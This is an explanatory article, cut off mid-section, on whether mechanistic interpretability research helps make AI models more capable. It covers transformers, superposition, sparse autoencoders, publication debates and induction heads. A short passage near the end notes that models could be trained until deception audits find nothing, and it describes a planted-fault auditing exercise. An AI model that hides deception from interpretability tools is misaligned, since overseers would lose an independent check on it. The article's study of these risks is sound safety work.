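# Does mechanistic interpretability research help make AI models more capable?

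## What interpretability researchers study and what would count as a capabilities insight

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers choose a network's design and training data, but an automatic training process sets the billions of numerical weights that determine what the network does. Developers do not know in advance what those weights will compute. The researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). In 2021, he and others at the AI company Anthropic compared the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program.

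Many interpretability researchers hope their work will make AI safer. A model can behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and examining its internal computations might reveal the difference. But knowing how a network works could also help developers build a stronger or cheaper one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says the research could lead to better monitoring and control of AI systems, and also to more efficient architectures and better training procedures. Research that serves both purposes is called dual-use, and a gain in capabilities that results from safety research is called a spillover.

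### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

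h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the residual stream before the layer, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. Because both modules only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier attention modules and MLPs. Researchers can therefore examine each contribution separately.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted mix of values to the current position. A token whose key matches the query more closely therefore contributes more of its value. Attention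 takes a lot of compute and memory, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length and the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds it to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

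After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is about 1.39, and if it gives a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps. Researchers also report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (4 and 2 in these two cases) and so also falls as predictions improve.

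### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that represents a recognisable concept, such as the colour red or a tone of praise. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if it predicts when the concept is present and changing it changes the model's behaviour to match. Researchers usually look for features as directions, and they measure a feature's strength by how far the network's activity vector points in that direction. This works for many concepts, though some have a more complicated geometry. A circuit is a group of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it then.

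Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to identify features by looking at single neurons. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a very small network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as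 the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. The nonlinear function removes the negative readings. The positive ones remain as noise, but this noise adds less error than losing three features would, provided that features are seldom active together.

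The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues guessed from this that real networks behave like noisy copies of much larger ones, but warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results applied to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

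If features do share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network. Its encoder takes a vector *h* of the model's activity and turns it into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder *D* then rebuilds *h* by adding up fixed directions, one for each entry of *z* that is not zero. Training minimises

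‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Penalizing the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Some later versions keep only the *k* largest entries.

Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature. Researchers interpret it by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme, often with a language model's help. But in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the entries may never activate, and others duplicate each other. A more accurate reconstruction also does not reliably make the features more useful.

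### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Training an autoencoder on a large model is expensive, and it makes sense mainly if the neurons are hard to read directly. Evidence that they are comes from studies such as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024 and examined Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper compared a sample of autoencoder features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random features, the neurons were much harder to interpret.

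Several groups challenged this picture in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original example of superposition, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread that example. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

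Researchers at Anthropic found support for part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a whole MLP. Many of the features the transcoders had learned were near copies of single neurons, and only these features corresponded stably to something in the original network.

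The measurements are less contradictory than the titles suggest. A neuron can have an interpretable function and still match no autoencoder feature, and a neuron that responds to unrelated texts can still add one concept at a time. The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron may therefore be interpretable while a full explanation of a single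 prediction remains enormous. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90% estimate.

The dispute matters for capabilities because readable neurons would make every kind of interpretability finding easier to reach, including findings that help developers. It also includes a case where work on performance helped interpretability. When Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

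### Four kinds of capabilities insight

A capabilities insight is a finding that lets developers build a model that performs better, or one that performs as well with less compute, data or memory.

| Kind of insight | What the developer changes | How the gain shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better architecture | The network's design, before training | Lower loss or higher test scores at the same size and training cost |
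| Cheaper training | The data or the training procedure | The same performance from less data or compute |
| Cheaper running | How the finished model computes its answers | The same answers with less time or memory per token |
| Better behaviour from an existing model | Its internal activity, or a small part of its weights | Higher test scores without a new full training run |

Sharkey and colleagues give possible examples of all four, most of which they present as hopes. Researchers might build components around computations they already understand, choose training examples by tracing their influence on the model, find steps a model can skip without changing its answer, or repair faults in its reasoning by intervening while it runs. The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues shows how far a plausible use can be from a working one. If 92% of a set of activations barely matter, skipping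 them ought to save computation. But the researchers identified the weak activations after computing them, and a developer who wanted the full saving would have to predict which ones will be weak.

Some benefits of interpretability do not meet the definition of a capabilities insight. Researchers have extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which improved the human players but did not change AlphaZero. Making a model refuse requests for help with weapons also does not make it more capable. A change that reduces false statements is harder to classify, because it makes a model both safer and more useful to customers.

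### Did the finding guide the technique?

Published work on model internals is often associated with performance gains that it did not cause. To judge whether a finding contributed to a gain, it helps to ask whether the finding shaped the technique before anyone built it or explained afterwards why the technique worked. It also helps to ask whether developers would probably have arrived at the technique anyway.

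In an invented example, a small language model fails to add numbers of more than eight digits. A researcher finds a group of attention heads that line up digits of the same place value, and confirms their role by switching them off, which ruins the model's addition. Beyond eight digits, these heads attend to the wrong column because the model marks positions too imprecisely. Guided by this finding, an engineer marks each digit with its place value and gets a model that adds numbers of twenty digits.

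Suppose instead that the engineer had never heard of the research, tried thirty ways of marking positions and kept the one with the lowest loss. The researcher later shows that the improved model's heads now find the right column. This explanation is just as true, but it did not contribute to the improvement, which the developers had already made. Someone could still use it to develop another technique that fixes multiplication, so whether a finding counts as a capabilities insight has to be judged separately for each technique.

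Even when research guided a design, how much it contributed depends on when others would have found the design without it. If a rival company would have found the same marking by trial and error four months later, the research brought the gain forward by four months. If everyone else had blamed the failure on a shortage of training data, it brought the gain forward by much longer. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but it helps to know whether other teams reached the same design independently and whether the design contains something that an ordinary search would have been unlikely to try. An author's own account helps too, though scientific papers tend to make the path to a result look more orderly than it was. A citation in an introduction is weak evidence that the cited finding guided the work.

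### Where the field shades into ordinary experiment

The answer also depends on which research counts as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term. The narrow technical use covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical use covers any description of a network's internals. Of the two cultural uses, one covers all research by the community that grew up around Olah's work, and the other covers all interpretability research.

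Barez and colleagues use the term in close to its narrow technical sense. They require a study to examine a model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which an explanation must be falsifiable and must cover the whole causal process from input to output. The second requirement would exclude most of the field's early work, even the work on induction heads, which explains only one step of that process.

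Under a loose definition, mechanistic interpretability is hard to distinguish from everyday engineering. An engineer who deletes a model's layers one at a time and records the loss examines and intervenes on the model's internals but learns nothing about what the layers compute. Someone who plots where attention goes and notices a regularity learns a little more. In the clearest cases of mechanistic interpretability, researchers identify what a component computes and confirm it by intervention. Studies that only measure internal activity are borderline, and counting them makes the field's contribution to capabilities look considerably larger.

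The cultural use is the relevant one for some decisions. A safety organisation deciding whether to fund or publish interpretability work needs to know what its own kind of researcher tends to produce. Engineers who study attention patterns to save memory would continue their work regardless of its decision.

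## The arguments of Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic runs a large interpretability program and also sells some of the most capable language models, so both uses of the research matter to it. The views that Anthropic and its researchers have published are more guarded than some accounts suggest. According to those accounts, the company considers interpretability among the least dual-use kinds of safety research. That phrase does not appear in Anthropic's 2023 statement of its research strategy, chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability, or Olah's public reply to a question about what the company publishes.

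### What Anthropic and its researchers have said

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three groups. Capabilities research makes models more efficient or better at tasks in general, and Anthropic mostly does not publish it, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Alignment science, which includes mechanistic interpretability, investigates whether such methods work. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment capabilities methods are often economically valuable, but does not say the same of alignment science.

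Anthropic groups its research projects by purpose, which does not determine what other people do with the results. The grouping therefore does not by itself show that the company expects interpretability to be less useful for building stronger models. Anthropic says it pursues interpretability because the possible safety benefit is large. It calls the research a "big, risky bet" that might one day let researchers audit a model as programmers review code.

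Soon after the statement appeared, a reader asked whether more interpretability research should stay private. Olah replied that Anthropic does not consider any area of research "blanket safe to publish". The company weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal review for difficult cases. Olah declined to describe what the company regards as safe because he thought a detailed public discussion would be irresponsible. The policy suggests that Anthropic thinks interpretability research could help capabilities.

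The fullest account of Olah's reasoning is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which dates from before Anthropic, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote it after discussing the subject with Olah at length, and warned that it was Hubinger's own interpretation. Hubinger asks whether interpretability speeds up capabilities and answers, "Yes, it probably does". Olah agreed that this was a downside, but was willing to bet that the benefits were larger.

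The bet depends on how developers will design future models. At the time, they mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best on benchmarks, and some had automated the search. If people who understand a model can improve it more than such a search can, interpretability will speed up capabilities. It will also give the whole field a reason to understand what it builds, which Olah expected to help safety considerably. In his analogy, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but someone who has seen a structural analysis will notice when it is missing. If automated search works better, interpretability will not speed up design, but researchers can still use it to audit finished models.

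One can write the bet as a sum. Let *A* be the safety value of auditing and similar uses, *p* the probability that understanding beats automated search, *B* the safety benefit of a field that designs its models deliberately, and *C* the harm from faster progress. The expected value of the research is then roughly

A + p(B − C)

Olah bets that *B* is larger than *C*, which would make the research worthwhile whatever the value of *p*. Someone who thinks *C* is larger can still support the research if *p* is small or *A* is large.

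The argument's weak point is timing, because a more efficient design could speed up a single developer within months, while *B* requires much of the field to change how it works. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, discuss a discovery that makes transformers both more efficient and easier to interpret. They think a world with such models might be safer, but they expect developers to modify the new design quickly by trial and error and make it harder to interpret again, which would undo much of the benefit but leave the harm.

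Amodei's later essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), is about a different danger. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and worries that interpretability will lose. He wants it to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to invest more, arguing that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Such an advantage need not involve insights that make models more capable, since a bank might prefer a model whose decisions it can explain to an equally capable one.

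But Amodei also hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, along with any tendency to deceive. A developer who knows why a model is weak at a task has a good starting point for improving it. Amodei does not discuss this use, or the possibility that interpretability might speed up the AI progress it is meant to outpace.

### The reassuring case

Those who see little danger argue that developers have made most of their progress through scale and trial and error, and that interpretability researchers understand too little to improve on those methods. They also argue that what researchers do understand helps safety more than it helps capabilities.

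The history supports the claim about scale and trial and error. Anthropic attributes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to a roughly 250-fold increase in computing power. It also lists better algorithms as one of the three main sources of progress, but people can improve an algorithm without understanding what the trained network computes. Hobbhahn and Chan think that most advances came from high-level ideas combined with trial and error. They knew of only two papers on capabilities that owed much to interpreting particular networks. In both cases the researchers confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because of worry about H3, a language-model architecture that became the critics' main example.

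Chan later commented on H3 itself in a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the architecture. He wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that he knew of none that had contributed to a leading model or lasted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods that build in human insight. Participants in the same discussion named attention, residual connections, better ways of encoding token positions, and layer normalisation (a rescaling step) as exceptions. These make up much of the modern transformer, so even if most structural ideas fail at scale, the few that survive can matter a great deal.

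Interpretability can also be credited with more past improvements if it is defined more broadly. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. He grants that some of this work may have been informal and mixed with intuition and experiment, but he still counts it as interpretability. Much of it might not qualify under the narrow technical definition.

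Trial and error may also become less attractive. In a reply to Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), a commenter who had doubted that interpretability leads to capabilities advances relayed a partial counterargument. Experiments cost more as models grow, so developers may look elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability is an obvious place to look. Developers can still experiment on small models, but if Chan is right that few improvements still work at scale, those experiments are an unreliable guide, and an explanation of why a change works becomes more valuable.

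The claim that understanding lags behind practice was hard to dispute in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers, and one, Lucius, wrote that the field had barely begun to understand the insides of networks. His proposed standard for real understanding was the ability to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Others measured the gap by replacing part of a network with an explanation of that part. According to one reply to a 2023 critique of interpretability, the modified network usually performed worse than a far smaller model, even though researchers had picked the parts that were easiest to explain.

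This premise offers little lasting reassurance, because it also counts against the safety benefits. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Hobbhahn and Chan that interpretability had so far had fairly little impact on either capabilities or alignment, mostly because researchers were not very good at it. He expected that a thorough understanding of models would be valuable for both. Lucius, Hobbhahn and Chan also expect the benefits to rise together. If they are right, nobody can defend the research by arguing that it could make AI safe but is too weak to make it more capable.

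The gap has also narrowed. In 2025 Amodei reported that researchers had identified millions of concepts inside a model and begun to trace how it reached an answer, neither of which had been possible a year earlier. But the most ambitious goal, reverse-engineering models completely, has receded, and Nanda had by then moved away from it. Partial understanding may be enough to find a fault in a network but not to design a better one, though the first partial results may not be the ones that help safety.

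One argument for the remaining premise, that interpretability favours safety, comes from a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The commenter argued that publication does much more for interpretability's relative progress because few people work on interpretability and very many on capabilities. Whether this follows depends on how a finding helps. If, to use invented numbers, 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, a finding that saves each group ten person-years of work brings interpretability forward by a tenth of a year and capabilities by a thousandth. But a tool that makes everyone in both groups 1% more productive gives neither group an advantage. An explanation of a single circuit mostly saves a fixed amount of labour, whereas a good general debugging tool would raise everyone's productivity.

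Another argument is that most methods for making a network easier to interpret tend to make it worse at its task, as Stephen Casper notes in an opinion that Hobbhahn and Chan also print. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, although some reduced performance very little. This evidence applies mainly to networks that researchers build to be interpretable, because studying ordinary networks can produce ideas for a stronger design without making any network more interpretable.

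Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who researches and teaches AI safety, makes the most direct objection. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) argues that the same insight is easier to use for capabilities than for safety. Developers can measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate, but nobody has a comparably clear measure of whether a model is safe. His example is the logit lens, which reads a provisional prediction from a model's middle layers. In his view, its concrete application has been to speed up models, not to catch deception. However, he acknowledges that the speed-up paper he has in mind uses a very similar method without citing the logit lens. This weakens the example, because the method's developers may have found the idea on their own.

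The difference in measurability is a better argument than the example, and it also limits the argument from numbers. If each capabilities researcher can exploit a finding more easily than each safety researcher can, the safety field's small size no longer guarantees that it gains more. Which field gains more then depends largely on the finding. A method for detecting one kind of deception gives a capabilities researcher little to measure, while a discovery about why a network fails on long texts suggests an experiment with a clear score.

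### The worried case

The critics argue that developers can use an understanding of how models work to improve them, instead of relying on trial and error. They also argue that publication makes this understanding available to every developer, and that the danger will grow as the field succeeds. Their argument does not depend on interpretability having already produced large gains.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways that understanding a network could improve on blind search. Trying to make a network more interpretable might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no such case. A finding might give a developer the idea for a new design, as in the two papers that drew on induction heads. Or a tool might speed up trial and error, though not replace it. If a tool reliably showed whether a model had learned a concept its developer wanted it to learn, engineers could adjust the training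 and check again without waiting for indirect evidence from test scores. This gain would be hard to trace because no published design would contain an interpretability finding.

Much larger gains would require much deeper understanding. Lucius sees little sign that current architectures are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow, since developers found them mostly by guesswork. A commenter on Segerie's post imagined researchers translating a trained network into an ordinary, readable program. The program would probably run faster and take up less space, and its owner could use the freed resources to build something bigger. The commenter wondered whether interpretability could ever catch up with the progress it would cause.

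A participant in the LessWrong discussion drew a more general conclusion, that making AI strong and making it safe are "all one tech tree". On this view, neural network theory does not divide into a safe branch and a dangerous one, just as quantum mechanics does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. The participant also argued that building a strong system is probably easier than controlling its aims, so anyone who learns to control a system's aims will have learned most of what it takes to build a strong one.

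Another participant replied that the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any physics secret. The participant said that a physicist with a specific reason to think a result will help to build a bomb should be careful, but that a vague possibility is not a reason to withhold a whole field. The participant also argued that improving the training of networks is difficult even for the many people trying to do it, so research with another aim is unlikely to do it by accident. The critic answered that the scientists who studied nuclear fission had not been working on weapons either. The analogy shows that research with a harmless aim can have dangerous uses, but it does not show how often this happens, and most research in physics has not led to a weapon.

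Publication matters because researchers cannot withdraw a finding once other people have read it. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most people in machine learning care more about making models better than about making them safe, so a wider audience will include a larger share of readers looking for ways to improve models. In the LessWrong discussion, James Payor judged Anthropic's work on transformer circuits excellent but "pretty harmful to publish". He described a pattern in which interpretability researchers gain some understanding of current networks, and capabilities researchers then use it to build a more complicated network that nobody understands. He admitted that his examples of this pattern were not great.

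The main reply is that secrecy would damage interpretability itself. A commenter on Soares's post, whom others identified as 1a3orn, objected that critics picture interpretability as a theory that needs one great insight, when much of it consists of software tools that improve as thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that everyone could look inside their models and did so. The six-month figure is a thought experiment, not an estimate. The trade is worthwhile only if looking inside a model reveals the problems that matter, which nobody had shown in 2023.

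Openness also attracts new researchers. An academic at the University of Melbourne argued in the same LessWrong discussion that his colleagues would publish something anyway, and that he would rather they published interpretability than ordinary capabilities research. He conceded that they would be drawn to the dual-use kinds. Payor worried that capabilities researchers will give the most prestige to whatever helps them most, and that a field seeking their approval will drift toward such work. Both may be right, since recruitment could slow capabilities research a little by taking people out of it and also make interpretability more dual-use.

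There are signs of the drift that Payor feared. Potts urges interpretability researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and to learn from the analyses that guided past innovations. Nanda said in 2023 that he would be sad to see a field in which pushing hard to make models better was the high-status activity. Potts and Nanda disagree about what the field is for, and how that question is answered will affect the field's dual-use character at least as much as any rule about publication.

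Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that the danger of interpretability research advancing capabilities will grow. He supports the research and considers it some of the best safety work that many people can pursue in small steps. In his post he guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expects that if the field succeeds well enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers will first find serious capabilities improvements and will then have to start working in private. He also thinks that people who want AI insights kept secret should worry about open capabilities research long before they worry about interpretability.

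Segerie reaches a harsher conclusion from similar premises. He argues that interpretability becomes too dangerous to publish once it becomes useful, and that the world is not coordinated enough to do it in public. In a later review of his post, he wrote that some of his claims were now incorrect and that he had become more optimistic about the research, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and related methods for reading and changing a model's internal representations. This answers his doubts about whether interpretability can work, but not his worry about dual use, which becomes more pressing if the research works better than he had thought.

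Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply to Segerie. Ngo argues that it is a mistake to demand a list of a new science's uses in advance, because great discoveries open up possibilities that nobody could have imagined beforehand. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. This is a persuasive defence of basic research, but the unforeseen uses could be in capabilities as well as safety, so Ngo's argument gives no reason to expect interpretability to help one more than the other.

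A good record so far also gives limited reassurance. Hobbhahn and Chan think that most findings have little effect and a few have very large ones. For instance, a breakthrough on superposition might greatly advance the understanding of language models and also reduce the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one. Chan similarly thought that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

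This makes the worry difficult to refute, since any number of harmless years is consistent with it. But part of Soares's prediction is testable. He expects capabilities gains to come before the safety benefits that would justify the research. If interpretability became clearly useful for finding dangerous behaviour while developers still gained little from it, that would count against him. Amodei offers some early evidence of safety benefits. He describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others had to find it, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Finding a planted fault is much easier than finding an unknown one in a leading model, so the exercise falls well short of the success Soares has in mind.

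### What to publish

Proposals for handling the risk range from publishing nearly everything to avoiding some of the research altogether. A researcher who signed his opinion for Hobbhahn and Chan only as Richard favours publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work, because he thinks people should worry about many other things first.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing." An author would first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and would publish low-risk work widely. There are several steps between a private document and a major conference, including a post on a safety forum, where a larger share of readers care about safety. Hobbhahn and Chan rate fundamental insights into how networks work as the riskiest, because these can change architectures or training methods. Methods for detecting a particular property inside a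 network carry less risk, and discovering another circuit carries very little.

The scheme requires authors to judge a finding's uses before anyone has tried them. One of the critics on LessWrong doubted that they could, since a field may take years to work out what an insight is good for. A forum post can also reach people beyond its intended audience. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that Nanda's study of how a small network learned arithmetic circulated widely among academics after his summary went viral on Twitter.

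Soares would prefer a network of researchers from many organisations who share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. This would keep more of the benefits of collaboration than secrecy within single groups. Lucius wants the field to establish confidentiality agreements early, even informal ones, so that they are in place when needed. But several of the largest interpretability teams work inside companies that compete to build the strongest models. Even if their researchers promised not to work on capabilities themselves, they could hardly guarantee that their colleagues would not use what they had learned.

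Casper and Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that if a project would be too risky to publish, researchers should usually choose a different one from the start. This avoids the need for secrecy, but it requires even more foresight than deciding whether to publish, because the finding does not exist yet. Nanda would not apply the test strictly. He thinks trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse the field, and that newcomers in particular worry far too much. He suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

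Apart from concerns about capabilities, one reason to withhold research is that developers who know exactly how auditors look for deception could train models until the audit finds nothing, even if the deception remains. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking exam questions. Amodei accepts the same reasoning within a single company. He recommends that developers be very hesitant to train important models directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools would then stop providing an independent check.

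Anthropic's own practice is closest to differential publishing. It has released much of its interpretability research, including the studies of induction heads and superposition, and Olah has described how it reviews findings case by case before publication. The company has not disclosed its criteria or said how often it withholds a finding, so outsiders cannot treat the published work as a representative sample. If the review works as intended, the company has withheld the findings most useful for capabilities, and people who judge interpretability by the published work will underestimate its risks.

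Some critics suspect that Anthropic's interests shape its interpretability research. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter guessed that the company's interpretability researchers feel considerable pressure to excite their colleagues, who are most excited by better models. Another thought the team probably chose its own directions almost freely and felt the company's influence mainly through hiring and culture. Neither offered evidence from inside the company. Even if the team had complete freedom, its work could still help Anthropic make its models more capable, because its colleagues can read the results before anyone else does.

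## How induction heads work and what Anthropic's experiments showed

Both of the capabilities papers that Hobbhahn and Chan traced to interpretability drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) worked out how induction heads operate in very small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) then argued that they might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns or tasks from its prompt without changing its weights. The second paper also introduced the smeared key, a small architectural change based on how induction heads work.

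### A circuit of two heads

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, nearly all the heads worked independently, but several second-layer heads used the output of one first-layer head. This first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token and copies information about it to the current position. The second-layer heads that use this information are the induction heads. They attend to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copy the token at that position.

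Suppose a text begins "Ada Byron wrote and Ada", with one token per word, and the model has to predict the next token.

| Position | Token | Mark from the first-layer head | Does the mark match the current token, "Ada"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ada | none | no |
| 2 | Byron | Ada | yes |
| 3 | wrote | Byron | no |
| 4 | and | wrote | no |
| 5 | Ada | and | no |

At position 5, the induction head forms its query from "Ada". Its keys come from the marks, so only position 2 matches. Suppose the matching position scores 6 and the other four score 0. Position 2 then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 4) of the attention, or about 99%. The value comes from the token at position 2, so the head copies "Byron" and raises its probability. If the text does continue with "Byron", the head at position 6 attends to position 3 and predicts "wrote". The circuit can repeat a long passage this way, one token at a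 time. When nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete the explanation was in similar two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues included the results in their paper. The researchers replaced a head's attention with a simple rule and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss the rule preserved. For the first-layer head, the rule "always attend to the previous token" preserved 99%. For the induction head, a rule based on exact matches preserved about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens added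 10 percentage points. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained, even in these simple models.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, a head's score for an earlier token *xᵢ* depends only on that token's key and the query of the current token *xⱼ*:

score = q(xⱼ) · k(xᵢ)

Induction needs a score that depends on *xⱼ* and *xᵢ₋₁*, the token before the one the head will copy. In the first layer, *xᵢ* contains no information about *xᵢ₋₁*.

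The next token should be "Byron" after "Ada Byron met Mary Shelley. Ada" and "Shelley" after "Ada Shelley met Mary Byron. Ada". Apart from any preference for certain positions, the score a first-layer head gives each surname is the same in both texts. The head can learn that surnames often follow first names and raise the probability of both, but it cannot identify which one belongs to Ada. Elhage and colleagues found this cruder copying in a one-layer model, where 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens to places where they were plausible.

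A large enough one-layer model could still do the task some other way. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do it. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange when each has only part of an input.

Two layers can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, in which the earlier head copies the position of the first "Ada" to the second, and the induction head then attends to the token just after the first. An engineer who wanted to build this behaviour into a model could therefore choose between mechanisms.

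### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the smallest with one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not read the circuit from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability.

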